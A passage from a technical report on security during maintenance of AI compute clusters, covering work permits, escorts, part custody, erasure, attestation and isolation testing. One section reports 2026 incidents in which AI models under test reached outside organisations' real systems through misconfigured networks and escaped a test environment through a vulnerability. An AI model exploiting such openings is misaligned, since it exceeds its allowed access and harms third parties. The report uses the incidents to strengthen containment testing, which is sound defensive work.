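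An AI operator also has no model that would supply the numbers. The guideline accepts a qualitative method, which the operator could copy by listing the functions a cluster must keep, such as removing heat, detecting fire, keeping out unauthorized people and recording traffic for a verifier. Before each job, the shift manager would count the working ways to perform each function. If the job would reduce any count to zero, the manager would have to postpone it or first put a temporary safeguard, called a compensatory measure, in place.

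The benefit of such precautions is hard to measure, even in nuclear power. The guideline sorts them into four categories: awareness of the risk, the duration of the work, the size of the risk increase, and thresholds for configurations to avoid. When NRC inspectors grade a failure to manage risk, they credit a plant that took precautions in one or two categories with cutting the risk by about a factor of three, and a plant that took them in three or more with cutting it by a factor of ten. The manual describes this as a simple screening rule, adopted because many of the benefits cannot be quantified, so operators elsewhere should not treat it as evidence that a briefing and a guard make a job ten times safer.

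### Three crews in one hall

In this invented example, three crews arrive at the same data hall at 08:00, each with an approved permit. Mechanics will drain cooling loop A for six hours. Loop B can carry the whole load, so the hall loses only its backup cooling. Builders will drill into the ceiling for four hours and have asked for the smoke detectors to be switched off because dust would trigger them. A security contractor will spend three hours replacing the access-control panel, which runs the badge readers and door locks.

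Each job looks reasonable alone, but the combination has builders drilling near the pipes of the only working cooling loop. If the builders hit one, the equipment could overheat in a room without smoke detection. Many buildings also use the fire alarm to unlock doors, and here both the detectors and the panel are off. The staff who need to reach loop B's valves might be locked out because their badges no longer work.

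The table lists the safeguards each job would need. It is an illustration, not a published procedure, and a real site's fire rules may require more.

| Job | Protection lost | Conflict with the other jobs | Compensatory measures | Stop if |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drain loop A | Spare cooling | Drilling could damage loop B; dead badge readers could delay access to its valves | Keep drilling away from loop B; post someone at its valves; prepare to pause computing | Loop B's temperature or pressure leaves its normal range |
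| Drill the ceiling | Smoke detection, and any fire suppression it triggers | An overheating rack could burn unnoticed; the alarm may not unlock doors | Turn off only the nearest detectors; post a fire watch with a radio | The fire watch leaves, or anyone sees or smells smoke |
| Replace the access panel | Badge checks, door records and remote unlocking | People may be unable to leave, and firefighters unable to enter | Post a guard with a written log and keys; check that exits open by hand from inside | The guard leaves, or an exit does not open |

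The compensatory measures can also fail together. If the site has one spare guard, the builders may list him on their permit as the fire watch while the security contractor lists him on another as the door guard. If he leaves the door to investigate smoke, anyone can enter. The shift manager can catch this by listing the people assigned as safeguards and checking that no name appears twice.

It is better to do the jobs one at a time. If all three start at 08:00, the hall spends three hours without any of the three protections, another hour without two and two more hours without one. In sequence, the work takes 13 hours and each protection is out for just as long, but the hall never lacks more than one at a time. The panel work should go first, so that the doors work during the other jobs. The drilling comes next, while both cooling loops are running, and the mechanics start only after the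 detectors are back on.

American nuclear plants must already assess and manage harmful effects on both safety and security before they change their configuration, including for maintenance, under 10 CFR 73.58 (reproduced in CustomsMobile's *Safety/security interface requirements for nuclear power reactors*). This requirement may change. In June 2026 the NRC (2026) proposed replacing its prescriptive security rules with performance-based ones, and Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026) gives January 2027 as the expected date of the final version. A broader proposal on licensing and oversight would also apply to existing plants, according to Hale (2026), in *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed*.

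### When several organisations share a building

The three crews are easier to coordinate if one company controls the hall. Often, though, one company owns the building, a cloud provider rents it, and an AI developer rents computing from the provider. Vendors also send in their own technicians. The following division of duties is an example, and contracts or local law may require a different one.

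| Organisation | What it needs to know beforehand | What it should be able to stop |
|---|---|---|
| Facility owner | Every job that affects power, cooling, fire protection or doors | Any work in the building |
| Cloud provider | Which racks and customers lose a protection, and for how long | Work that affects its equipment |
| AI developer | Any loss of isolation, monitoring or door records for its racks | Its own computing, and non-urgent work on its racks |
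| Equipment vendor | Which energy sources are locked out and who else is nearby | Its own technicians' work |
| Emergency services | Loss of fire detection, water or an access route | Anything necessary during an emergency |
| Regulator | Whatever the law or licence requires | Whatever its legal powers cover |

One person has to keep the combined schedule, and the facility owner is the natural choice because every crew has to enter the facility. Each contractor can still use its own lockout procedures. *Lockout/Tagout*, a policy of the American university WPI, lets outside contractors follow their own programmes if these comply with OSHA's standard, but contractors who need help from university staff must also meet the university's requirements.

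Anyone on site, including a vendor's most junior technician, should be able to stop a job without asking permission. Restarting should require agreement from both the person who issued the permit and the person who raised the concern. A stop order should also specify what state to leave the equipment in, since walking away from a half-drained loop may be worse than spending ten minutes closing a valve. Similarly, NUMARC 93-01 advises that after an unexpected failure, reassessing the risk should not delay a crew that is restoring the equipment.

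The AI developer is the organisation most likely to learn too late that a protection will be out of service. The owner knows that a door panel is coming off the wall but may not know that the room behind it holds a valuable model. The cloud provider knows which customer uses the room but may pass on only "routine maintenance in Hall 2, no impact expected", meaning no impact on computing. A useful notice describes the effect on the customer's security, for example "Between 08:00 and 11:00, badge records for your racks will be unavailable. A guard will keep a written log." The developer can then move sensitive work elsewhere, send its own guard or ask for another day.

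The developer has to put such notices in the contract to get them. It should ask for a minimum notice period, a contact who answers at night, and a second message when the protection is working again. Emergency repairs cannot wait for the notice period, but the provider can still send a message when it switches a protection off. The same arrangement would suit a verifier whose network tap or seal is affected.

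A detailed notice could also help a thief, because it gives the time and place of a weakness. The provider should send it to a few named people over a protected channel and leave out other customers' details. The provider should still tell the customer about the gap, since the contractors and guards already know about it.

Developers also need a way to learn that a protection is out of service without relying on the provider's honesty or memory. If the door sensors, cameras and network taps each send the developer a signal every minute, the developer can tell that a protection has been lost when its signal stops. If a signal stops and the developer has received no notice, it should call the control room. This works only for equipment that can send signals directly to the developer, which the building's smoke detectors probably cannot do.

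### Rolling maintenance or a full shutdown

In rolling maintenance, crews work on one part of the cluster while the rest runs. Nuclear plants do similar maintenance while operating. In 1999 Dana Powers, who chaired an advisory committee to the NRC, wrote that this could cut costs and improve safety if properly managed, but he also noted the many configurations it could create. A building with 20 protections has 190 possible pairs that could be out of service together.

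According to NUMARC 93-01, some work carries less risk with the reactor running than during a shutdown, when many crews compete for the same specialists and some of the cooling systems matter most. A shutdown helps maintenance more in an AI cluster, which produces almost no heat once its computers are off, than in a reactor, which still produces heat. Mechanics can drain both cooling loops, and electricians can isolate a whole hall at one breaker. But the backup batteries are still charged and the drives still hold the model, so the battery hazards and the risk of theft remain.

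The cost depends on what is running. For example, a cluster might have ten halls with 10,000 accelerators each, and every hall might need six hours of work on one of its two cooling loops. If crews service one hall at a time while computing continues, the cluster loses no computing time unless something fails, but there will be 60 hours in total when one hall has no spare cooling. Shutting down the whole cluster for eight hours, including restart, loses 800,000 accelerator-hours, or $1.6 million at an assumed price of $2 per accelerator-hour.

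Shutting down the halls one at a time, for eight hours each, also loses 800,000 accelerator-hours if the other nine can keep running, and one team can do all the work. If a single training run needs all ten halls and stops each time, the loss rises to 8 million accelerator-hours, and one full shutdown with ten teams loses far less computing time.

Rolling maintenance is the sensible choice for most routine work, because the spare loop is meant to let crews service the other one. A shutdown is worth the disruption when a job removes the last working way to perform a function, or when nobody can show that the isolation is complete. Operators under pressure to finish a training run will tend to find reasons why neither condition applies, so it helps to write down the conditions for a shutdown before the run begins.

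### Signs of poor coordination

An overdue permit is the easiest warning sign to find. Either the crew is still working without permission, or it has left and nobody has checked the equipment. One overdue permit may only mean that a job ran late, but several at every shift change suggest that the control room no longer uses permits to track the work.

Repeated extensions are a more ambiguous warning sign, because a part may really be late. After the second or third extension, though, the temporary safeguards are being used as permanent ones, and a fire watch who was alert on Monday is probably distracted by Thursday. Other warning signs include a padlock left in place by someone who has gone home, crews that learn of each other's work only when they meet in the corridor, and a growing share of jobs marked urgent.

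At each shift change, staff can print the list of alarms and detectors that are switched off and compare it with the open permits. Every entry on the list should match an open permit, and every alarm or detector that a permit requires to be off should appear on the list. A detector that is off without a permit may have been forgotten after an earlier job, or someone may have turned it off deliberately. If a permit lists detectors as off but they are still on, work such as drilling could set off a false alarm and bring out the fire service.

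These signs may become unreliable if managers turn them into targets. If a supervisor's bonus depends on having no overdue permits, he can close each permit at 14:00 and open another at 14:01. The number overdue will then stay at zero even if loop A sits empty for a week. The time since each protection last worked is harder to disguise because a new permit does not reset it.

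## Controlling people, tools and parts during the work

A technician with a valid permit for one job can still copy a drive or leave a device behind while doing it. Operators limit this risk by controlling who does the work, which tools technicians use, and which parts enter and leave the building.

### What a technician can reach

An ordinary user's cluster account restricts what they can read and run, and the system records much of what they do. A technician working on the hardware can bypass those restrictions. With the case open, she can remove a drive, fit a small device between a cable and its socket, or connect to a diagnostic port, which manufacturers provide for examining hardware that will not start. She may know the administrator password for the management controller, and her laptop and test tools may not keep logs that the operator can inspect.

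The American research institute RAND concluded in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) that someone with physical access to a system can usually get meaningful access to the information on it. Encryption alone does not prevent this, because an intruder can leave behind a device or program that waits for a legitimate user to unlock the data. A USB cable with a hidden remote-control chip cost as little as $180.

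Maintenance, cleaning and support work gives people an authorised reason to enter, even if it does not involve the sensitive equipment. RAND cites attackers who posed as overnight janitors at a London office of the Sumitomo Mitsui bank and fitted computers with keyloggers, which record what people type. It also reports that almost 12 per cent of more than 20,000 US data breaches had some physical element, but those were breaches of every kind, so the figure does not show how often technicians steal data.

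An attacker might also deliberately break an important service, expecting staff to bypass defences as they rush to fix it. In RAND's example, staff connect a debugging device to a system that should stay isolated. An honest repair crew could therefore make a theft possible, so rules on tools have to apply during emergencies too.

### The maintenance controls in SP 800-53

NIST's SP 800-53 catalogue has 28 entries on maintenance, including optional enhancements. A private operator might have to meet some of them through FedRAMP, the programme that approves cloud services for US federal agencies. FedRAMP's *Maintenance (MA)* lists four of the 28 in the Class B baseline, ten in Class C and twelve in Class D.

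All three baselines require a list of authorised maintenance staff or organisations. Anyone without the right authorisation must work under a supervisor who has it and who is technically competent. *MA-5 Maintenance Personnel* reproduces NIST's commentary that this competence relates to the maintenance being done. A security guard could see a technician taking a drive but probably would not notice her fitting the wrong network card.

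Classes C and D require the operator to inspect tools for unauthorised modifications and to check diagnostic software for malicious code before use. A tool that holds the organisation's information has to stay on site unless staff wipe or destroy it, or a designated person grants an exemption. Few operators could properly inspect a visitor's laptop during an overnight repair. They could instead keep their own laptops, cables and diagnostic drives in the cage and lend them to whoever does the repair.

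Under every baseline, before equipment leaves for repair, a designated person must approve its removal and staff must erase the information the organisation has specified. According to *MA*, another copy of NIST's text, a useful maintenance record includes the date and time, the work done, the names of the workers and their escort, and the parts removed or replaced. Recording the escort's name gives an investigator a second person to ask about what happened.

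Remote maintenance has its own control, *MA-4 Nonlocal Maintenance*. It covers work over internal as well as external networks, so an employee at a desk upstairs and a vendor's engineer abroad both count as remote. The operator must approve, monitor and record the activity, and close the connection afterwards. Users must log in with more than one factor, using a method that an eavesdropper cannot record and replay.

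Suppose a vendor needs to examine a node's management controller. Staff could first move the node to an isolated network, then open a two-hour connection to that controller alone. An employee would watch the session and be able to cut it off. Afterwards, staff would close the connection and change the password the vendor used. These steps are an example, but Class D does require the vendor to work from a system about as secure as the one under repair. Otherwise, staff must remove the component and erase it before the remote work, then inspect and clean it before reconnecting.

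The other 16 entries are in none of the three baselines. They include reviewing logs of remote sessions for odd behaviour, confirming that a session has ended, and allowing only authorised people to use maintenance tools. Another would bar people who work near a system but not on it, such as air-conditioning engineers, from working unescorted without the required authorisation. An AI operator should probably adopt that one anyway, because a cooling repair can put a contractor within reach of a rack of drives.

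### Proposals for the highest security level

RAND's study ranks defences in five security levels. The highest, SL5, is meant to withstand the top-priority operations of the world's most capable state attackers. In her talk *Security*, Thiergart (2025) said that the SL5 Task Force, a cross-industry group she co-leads, aims to give American AI developers the option of deploying SL5 within three years.

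*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), the group's first draft standard, builds on SP 800-53 and requires all hardware on the protected network to be inside hardened "red zones". Only people with the highest of five private clearances may enter unescorted, and two authorised people must be present at all times. Someone with that clearance must continuously escort anyone else, including vendors, and the operator must log everything the escorted person does. Read strictly, these rules require three people at the rack whenever a vendor's technician makes a repair.

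Several of the draft's other rules don't mention repairs but would affect them. The protected network has no outside connections, so a vendor could not diagnose a fault remotely. Red zones allow no wireless devices, cameras or microphones, so the technician could not show the vendor the fault on a video call. Her test equipment would also need its wireless hardware removed or disabled. The draft bans cameras as conferencing equipment, but an operator that applied the ban to every camera could not film repairs.

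The March draft has no section on maintenance. It concentrates on measures that take years to prepare, such as buildings and chips, and leaves most controls from existing high-security baselines to later versions. The online edition updated in June, SL5 Task Force's *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), still has ten families of controls. For now, an operator aiming for SL5 would have to take its repair rules from the older baselines.

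It is hard to tell how much of this AI developers have adopted. Thiergart and colleagues thank security staff at Anthropic and OpenAI for contributing, but caution that being listed does not necessarily mean endorsement. A later RAND report on protecting research ideas suggests that most leading developers "might already be implementing" the measures for the lower levels, but this is a guess and not based on a survey. NIST is preparing sets of controls for AI systems, but does not require anyone to use them. NIST's *COSAiS Predictive AI annotated outline* (2026) assumes an organisation has already implemented the catalogue's moderate baseline.

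RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* proposes a separate design for running finished models, with strictly divided systems and one-way data links. RAND recommends it for national security, emergency response and pilot projects, but accepts that it is unsuitable for general use because it restricts physical access, fixes the software and limits connections. An operator that has to open nodes every day would find the access limits especially hard to meet.

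### Erasing secrets before the case opens

An escort can miss something, so it is safer if the technician has no access to sensitive data. FedRAMP's Class D baseline requires staff to erase the system's volatile memory (which normally loses its contents without power), and to remove or disconnect its drives and secure them, before anyone without the required authorisation starts work. Class C requires only the escort. On a node like those in IBM's Blue Vela cluster, following Class D would mean removing or disconnecting eight drives. Switching the node off may not be enough to clear its memory. RAND describes attackers freezing memory chips to preserve their contents long enough to copy them.

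The US government's standard for certifying cryptographic modules, FIPS 140-3, offers a stricter precedent. These modules are devices or programs that store keys and encrypt data, and some have a maintenance role, a mode for servicing them. The previous version, FIPS 140-2, required a module with this role to erase its unprotected secret keys whenever someone entered or left the role. FIPS 140-3 takes its detailed requirements from an international standard, ISO/IEC 19790, so an operator should check the current wording there and in the module's documentation before relying on this behaviour.

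Erasing keys on entry stops a technician from reading them, even when no one is watching. Erasing them again on exit removes any test keys she loaded and might remember. Neither step stops her from adding a hidden device that captures the new keys later, so someone still has to inspect the hardware.

The main drawback of erasing a module's keys is that it cannot resume work until authorised staff reload them. If nobody kept a backup, anything encrypted with those keys is lost. The SL5 draft requires network encryptors between sites to meet Level 3 of FIPS 140-3, and places two from different suppliers one after the other on each link. If servicing either one erased its keys, the whole link would stop until staff reloaded them. Thiergart and colleagues list backup arrangements for encryptors as an open question.

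A cluster operator could apply the same principle to ordinary nodes. Before a technician opens a node, software would move the node's work elsewhere, cancel the credentials it uses to join the network, and delete any keys stored on it. The node would get new credentials only after passing its tests.

### A spare on its way in

The following route for a spare network card is illustrative. It combines the NIST controls with the SL5 draft's rules on suppliers and inspection.

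1. **Order.** The buyer uses an approved supplier, which sends the card's serial number separately from the parcel.
2. **Delivery.** Two people check the parcel's seal and the serial number. They start a custody record, which lists who has the card, where and from what time. Every later handover adds a line.
3. **Quarantine.** The card goes into a locked store, apart from the approved spares, and nobody may take it for a repair.
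4. **Identity and firmware check.** On an isolated machine, staff compare the serial number the card reports with its label and any signed component record. They install the approved firmware and read the version again.
5. **Storage.** The card goes into a numbered tamper-evident bag in the store for approved spares.
6. **Issue.** The storekeeper picks a card at random from those of the right model and records the job number. The technician checks the serial number again at the rack.

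Issuing cards at random makes it harder for someone who has altered a card to know which node it will reach. Malicious firmware could pass the firmware check by faking the update and reporting the expected version. The SL5 draft therefore also calls for physical inspection of critical hardware, with techniques such as X-rays and electrical tests.

A quarantine need not delay repairs if the operator holds enough stock. With 8 to 21 repairs a day, each using one part, a five-day quarantine would keep 40 to 105 parts waiting at any time. The operator should reorder well before the store runs out, because the night shift will otherwise be tempted to take a card from quarantine. Unused spares can also bypass the checks. If a technician takes two cards to the rack and brings one back, the returned card should go into quarantine because it has been out of the store.

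Thiergart and colleagues propose that operators test a sample of accelerators before accepting delivery, to confirm that security features such as memory isolation work as specified. Sampling is good at finding a fault common to every chip but poor at finding a single altered one. If one accelerator in a delivery of 200 has been altered, testing 20 gives a 10 per cent chance of picking it. If ten have been altered, the chance of picking at least one rises to about 66 per cent. Finding an altered part also depends on the test being able to detect the alteration. Basic identity and firmware checks are quick enough to run on every part, so operators can reserve sampling for slow or destructive tests.

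### A failed node on its way out

A failed node may hold data outside its drives. The management controller stores passwords and network settings, and adapters and circuit boards have their own small memories. The operator needs a list of these components for each node model, because a technician who removes all the drives could easily believe that no data remains.

Staff can erase a working drive by overwriting it or, if it was fully encrypted from the start, by destroying every copy of the encryption key. Destroying the key takes seconds on a drive of any size, but data stored before encryption was switched on could still be readable. FedRAMP's controls require staff to erase the equipment but let the operator choose the method. Whichever method they use, staff should try to read the drive afterwards, because an erase command can fail.

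A drive that no longer responds may still contain readable data, since a specialist can sometimes repair its electronics. Staff cannot confirm that they have erased it, so the safe choice is to destroy it on site. Two people should record the serial number and watch the destruction. RAND describes discarded storage as an easy, low-risk opportunity for an attacker, who does not have to enter the building.

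Vendors often want failed parts back before they honour a warranty. The operator should negotiate the right to keep its drives when it buys the equipment, even if this costs more. If it returned 250 complete Blue Vela nodes in a month, it would first have to erase or destroy 2,000 drives. If it returned only the failed boards, staff would have far less to check, though they would still have to clear each board's memory.

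Someone could also report a working part as faulty to get it out of the building. Staff can check for this by testing the part in an isolated machine before sending it away. A single pass is weak evidence of a false report, because intermittent faults may not reappear, but staff should look more closely at a technician whose "failed" drives keep passing.

At the end of each day, the removed parts should balance:

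parts removed = parts returned to vendor + parts destroyed + parts still in store

Suppose staff have removed 120 drives since the last full count. They have destroyed 71, returned 38 to the vendor and put 10 in the store, so one is missing. A daily count narrows the search to the past day's jobs. Staff also need to match serial numbers, because the totals would still balance if someone stole a drive full of data and left a blank one in its place. The vendor's receipt should list the serial numbers of the drives that actually arrived.

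### Choosing who does the repair

An operator can combine several of these arrangements, for example by having vetted employees work in pairs and supervise a vendor's technician. The cost, speed and remaining risk given in the table below are estimates for a cluster, not measured results.

| Arrangement | Cost | Speed | Remaining insider risk | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two people at every job | Twice the labour at the rack | Fast if both are on shift | Collusion, or a partner who is not paying attention | SL5 draft requires it; no measured effect |
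| Vetted in-house staff | Screening, training and pay between jobs | Usually fastest | An employee recruited or pressured after screening | Thiergart and colleagues call private vetting inherently limited |
| Vendor technicians | Visit fees plus an escort | Depends on travel and contract | Unfamiliar people and tools; an escort who cannot follow the work | RAND gives cases of attacks through vendors; no rate |
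| Repair robots | High development cost | Potentially fast | People who program, repair and stock the robots | Basic network robots exist; no study of insider risk |

Having two employees on site do a repair can cost less than waiting a day for one vendor technician. If a repair takes an hour and a technician costs $60 an hour, the second employee adds $60 per job, or $15,000 in a month with 250 jobs. If an accelerator-hour is worth $2, an idle node with eight accelerators loses $16 an hour, or $384 over a day's wait, provided the cluster had work for that node.

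Operators who rent space in someone else's data centre may have to pay the owner's technicians by the job. *On-Site Service Changes* (2026), a notice from the large data centre company Equinix, describes support plans at two sites that count work in 30-minute steps, rounded up. Under such a plan, ten minutes spent reseating a cable counts as half an hour, and a second person could double that, which gives customers a financial reason to request only one technician.

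Two-person work helps against both mistakes and theft, but only if the second person understands the job and watches it. It is weaker against collusion, and NIST suggests rotating pairs. Suppose two of 40 technicians are working for an attacker. If pairs are fixed and assigned at random, the two have a 1 in 39 chance of being partners, in which case they work every job together. If the operator draws a new pair for every job, a given job has a 1 in 780 chance of going to both of them, which at 8 jobs a day would happen about once every 98 days. Rotation therefore makes it almost certain that they will eventually work together, but they cannot choose when. Rotation works best if technicians learn their partner and the rack only shortly before the job.

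Vetting reduces the number of such people on the staff. The SL5 draft would require an initial check for people with the highest clearance, including interviews with them and their references, and rescreening every 13 months. *Personnel Screening*, later guidance from the SL5 Task Force, describes vetting at the highest tiers as an active area of research. It offers two routes: a partnership with a government that can use its own powers of investigation, or a private scheme run by the industry. The task force expects the government route to give the strongest assurance, but that route might need new laws.

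Escorts can partly replace vetting. NRC's *Modernizing Security Requirements* (2026) proposes letting companies escort workers who are building a reactor instead of enrolling them in a fitness-for-duty programme. The proposal covers construction, not repairs to a running reactor, and it would be a poor precedent for giving an unvetted visitor access to drives that hold a model. In a cluster, an escort is a better substitute for vetting once staff have removed the drives and keys.

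Robots could remove people from many routine jobs. Microsoft has built basic robots for data centre networking and expects automated repairs to shorten outages and cause fewer follow-on failures, but it says a fully self-maintaining data centre is many years away. A robot cannot be bribed, but an attacker who took over its control software could reach every rack it serves. People would still have to load its spare parts and repair it, so the custody checks would still be necessary.

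## Testing equipment before it returns to service

Before anyone uses a repaired node again, the operator needs to check separately that it works, that it matches the approved configuration, and that the protections the job affected still work. If a technician replaces a failed network card and the node starts normally, she knows that the node works. But the new card may not have the approved firmware, or she may not have reconnected the network tap she unplugged to reach it.

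An operator can learn little about a node's configuration or protections from the fact that it works, because most protections do not improve speed. A firewall with no rules loaded, for example, still passes traffic, so its users would not notice a problem.

### Testing whether a node works

Microsoft has automated this kind of testing on at least one cluster. *SIGMA* (2025), a paper by Microsoft Research's SIGMA v-Team, describes a platform that managed 1,688 to 2,144 accelerators from March to early August 2025. The accelerators were a new type and failed often. Many training jobs crashed within 5 to 20 minutes, often before any calculation had begun, which suggested that some nodes were already faulty when the jobs started.

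When the platform finds a faulty node, it stops sending the node work and restarts the affected job on healthy ones. A reboot may fix a software fault. If the platform cannot correct a hardware fault, it opens a repair ticket with the diagnostic results attached. Software at Azure, Microsoft's cloud business, accepts those results without a manual check, takes the physical server out of use and starts the repair. Each node is a virtual machine, a computer defined in software, so Azure can move it to a healthy server without waiting for the repair. The platform then tests the node and gives it work only if it passes.

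A node that returns this way keeps its name but runs on different hardware, with all new serial numbers. The job log shows only that the same node left and came back. The configuration record therefore has to link each virtual machine to the server it runs on, and staff have to update that link before the node returns to service.

The paper gives two sets of times for recycling a node, which means finding the fault, replacing the node and testing it. The overview reports a fall from 116.36 hours to 11.87. A monthly breakdown shows a fall from 55.54 hours in March to 5.04 in August, but it assumes that replacement hardware is available immediately. In practice, the wait for servicing is the main bottleneck, so an operator deciding how many spares to hold should use the larger figures.

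In the breakdown, the time to detect a fault fell from 26.79 hours in March to 0.59 in August, and testing fell from 28.75 hours to 4.45, which was 88 per cent of the August total. Shortening the tests further would still recover very little computing time in a large cluster. With 8 to 21 repairs a day, tests of 4.45 hours would keep an average of about 1.5 to 4 nodes out of use. Another hour of security tests would add less than one node to that average.

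The platform's reliability also improved. The longest run of any large job before it failed rose from 24 hours in March to almost 80 in July. But Microsoft made several other improvements in the same months, and the longest run depends partly on luck, so the figures don't show how much the tests contributed.

The tests confirm that a node is stable and performs well, which is what a platform needs to keep training jobs running, but they do not check security. A node with altered firmware could still be fast and stable. By July the platform was handling almost 98 per cent of hardware failures without human intervention, so often nobody was involved who might have noticed something odd. Azure may check firmware and identity separately. An operator that needs those checks should not treat five hours as the time for a complete return to service.

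Even a test of whether equipment works can measure the wrong thing. Before training, the SIGMA team compared calculations on different types of accelerator, scoring full agreement as 1 and treating anything below 0.99 as abnormal. After ten training steps, the outputs of one part of the model scored 0.9998, but its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, scored only 0.16. Checking only the outputs would have missed this discrepancy. The team was comparing hardware and software platforms, not repaired nodes, but a short test after a repair could miss a similar error.

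### Secure boot, measured boot and attestation

To check the configuration, the operator needs to know what firmware the node loaded when it started. When a computer starts, a small program fixed permanently in a chip loads the main firmware, which loads a program that loads the operating system.

With secure boot, each boot stage checks the digital signature on the next one and runs it only if the signature is from an approved key. This stops unsigned firmware, but an old version with a known weakness may still have a valid signature, and secure boot will accept it unless someone has blocked that version.

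Measured boot keeps a record and does not block anything. Before each stage runs, the previous one calculates its hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anything in the firmware changes. It sends the hash to a security chip, usually the trusted platform module (TPM) that also anchors a signed component record. The TPM combines the hash with a value it already holds:

new value = hash(old value joined to the hash of the next stage)

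Software can add to this value but cannot set it to an arbitrary number, and the value normally resets only when the machine restarts. The final value therefore depends on every stage and the order in which the stages ran.

Attestation lets another computer check the result. The details differ between devices, but the usual steps are as follows.

1. The manufacturer gives the device a private key and signs a certificate for the matching public key. Many devices use this key only to vouch for a second key, which signs the reports.
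2. The device starts and measures each stage.
3. The checking computer sends the device a new random number.
4. The device signs the random number together with its measured values.
5. The checking computer verifies the signature and certificate. It also confirms that the random number is the one it just sent, which rules out a recording of an earlier report.
6. It compares the measured values with the approved ones. If they differ, the node stays isolated until someone explains why.

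The device supplies a log of the individual hashes because the final value does not identify which stage changed. The checking computer repeats the calculation from the log, and if the result matches the signed value, it can rely on the log to find the stage that changed.

The comparison is reliable only if the approved value is. Staff can calculate that value from the approved firmware files or copy it from a machine they have already checked. If they copy it from the node they have just repaired, the test will always pass. This mistake is easy to make after a firmware update, when every node fails the comparison and someone is in a hurry to clear the alarms.

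A valid attestation report shows what the device loaded at start-up. It does not show that the approved firmware is free of flaws, that nobody has interfered with the running software since, or that the device is in the right rack. Researchers with physical access to the hardware have defeated some attestation schemes, and O'Gara and colleagues list physical tampering among the open challenges. Attestation is useful evidence after a repair, but the repair gave someone physical access to the device, so the operator still needs the controls on people and parts.

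### Which components can report

In *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property*, Aarne says that processors, GPUs and network chips can already attest to their identity and security updates. He describes the existing technologies as a patchwork and wants precise standards that would extend them to a whole data centre. Until such standards exist, an operator has to find out what each hardware model in the building can report. The table is only a general guide because individual products differ.

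| Component | What it can usually report | What staff still need to check |
|---|---|---|
| Processors, GPUs and network chips | Signed identity and firmware, on models that support attestation | Whether the part is in the recorded position |
| Management controllers, switches and drives | Serial number and firmware version, signed on some models only | Whether an unsigned report agrees with the label and the supplier's record |
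| Power units, batteries, and door and leak sensors | Status and readings, usually unsigned | Whether the reading changes when someone triggers it |
| Cables, seals, coolant hoses and blanking plates | Nothing | Position and condition, by eye |

Attestation provides the most information about processors and none about cables. Relying on it alone leaves a serious gap after a repair, when a misplaced cable is one of the more likely mistakes.

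### Inspecting parts and cables

Visual inspection works best when the inspector can compare the equipment with photographs taken before the job. The inspector looks for broken seals, forgotten tools, missing blanking plates and anything that was not there before. If the site bans cameras, a drawing of the rack can replace the photographs, although a small added device is harder to spot with a drawing.

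Next, the inspector compares the serial numbers on the part's label, in its electronic report and in the record, much as staff did when the spare arrived. If the label and the record agree but the electronic number differs, someone may have moved a label from one part to another, or a repairer may have replaced a circuit board inside the part but kept the old case.

Cables have to be compared with the map because a link light shows only that something is connected at the other end. Most switches and network cards can send their name and port to the device directly connected to them. Software can collect these announcements and compare them with the map, which would quickly show if two of a node's 13 cables had been swapped. A passive device in the middle of a cable sends no announcements, so someone also has to trace the cable by eye. On an optical link, weaker light than before the job may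 mean that something is diverting part of the signal, but a dirty connector has the same effect.

### Testing the protections

An alarm test should start at the sensor and end with the person who would have to respond, because the test button on a panel may check only the panel. To test a rack door sensor, one employee opens the door while another in the control room confirms that the right rack appears on the screen. Staff should warn the monitoring company or fire service beforehand, and tell them when the test is over so that they do not ignore a real alarm.

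In a failover test, staff switch off one source of power, cooling or network service and check that the backup takes over. They should test the node under full load, because a power supply that can run an idle node may not be able to run a busy one. Ideally, they do this before the node rejoins the cluster, so that a failed test doesn't interrupt anyone's work. Afterwards, someone has to confirm that everything is switched back on, since the closed valves at Three Mile Island had probably been left that way after a test.

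Staff test isolation by working from inside the isolated network and trying to make connections that should fail. Two disclosures in 2026 show why a written description of the network can't replace this test. Neither incident involved a hardware repair, but a repair could leave the same kind of opening.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes tests of its AI models in an environment run by Irregular, an outside testing company. The models' instructions stated that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration gave them access, and models reached the real systems of three outside organisations. Anthropic attributes the error to a misunderstanding between the two companies, neither of which knew the connection was open. The earliest incident dated from April, and Anthropic discovered the problem in late July, when it reviewed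 141,006 test runs. It concluded that carefully validating every internet path beforehand would have helped reveal the problem sooner.

Meta disclosed a similar case in August. It said that a misconfiguration by Irregular had given a Meta model internet access, and that the model had exploited a weakness in an outside service (The Star, *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing*, 2026). Irregular told NPR (2026) that this was the same kind of incident as Anthropic's.

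In Anthropic's case, someone at a machine in the environment could probably have found the open path by trying to load an outside web page. A thorough test needs more attempts. Suppose a test environment is meant to be isolated from four other networks except for a few approved services. A firewall can block traffic in one direction and allow it in the other, so a test has to try both directions for each network. That takes eight attempts, or 16 if the equipment uses both IPv4 and IPv6. Software can run all 16 in minutes and repeat them after every change.

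A failed connection is good evidence that the firewall works only if the connection could have succeeded without it. If the tester's cable is loose, every forbidden connection will fail and the firewall will appear to work. The tester should therefore make a permitted connection first, from the same machine and through the same port, and check that the target of each forbidden attempt is switched on.

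These tests find open paths, but not unknown flaws in the software that blocks other paths. Anthropic contrasts its own incidents with one at OpenAI, where models escaped a test environment through a previously unknown vulnerability. Testing a list of forbidden connections would probably not have revealed that vulnerability, so the operator also needs to watch for unexpected outgoing traffic after the equipment returns to service.

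### Missed warnings in the Optus outage

On 18 September 2025, many customers of the Australian telephone company Optus could not reach Triple Zero, the country's emergency number. *Inquiry into deadly Optus emergency call outage found failures in firewall upgrade* (Manekar and Lahiri, 2025) reports that the outage lasted almost 14 hours and that two of the failed calls resulted in deaths. Of 605 attempted emergency calls, 455 did not connect.

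Optus had asked its contractor Nokia to upgrade 18 firewalls, and the first 15 upgrades had succeeded. For the next one, engineers locked a gateway, a point through which calls pass, so that it would carry no traffic, but they did not divert the traffic first. Ordinary calls soon took another path, but most emergency calls did not.

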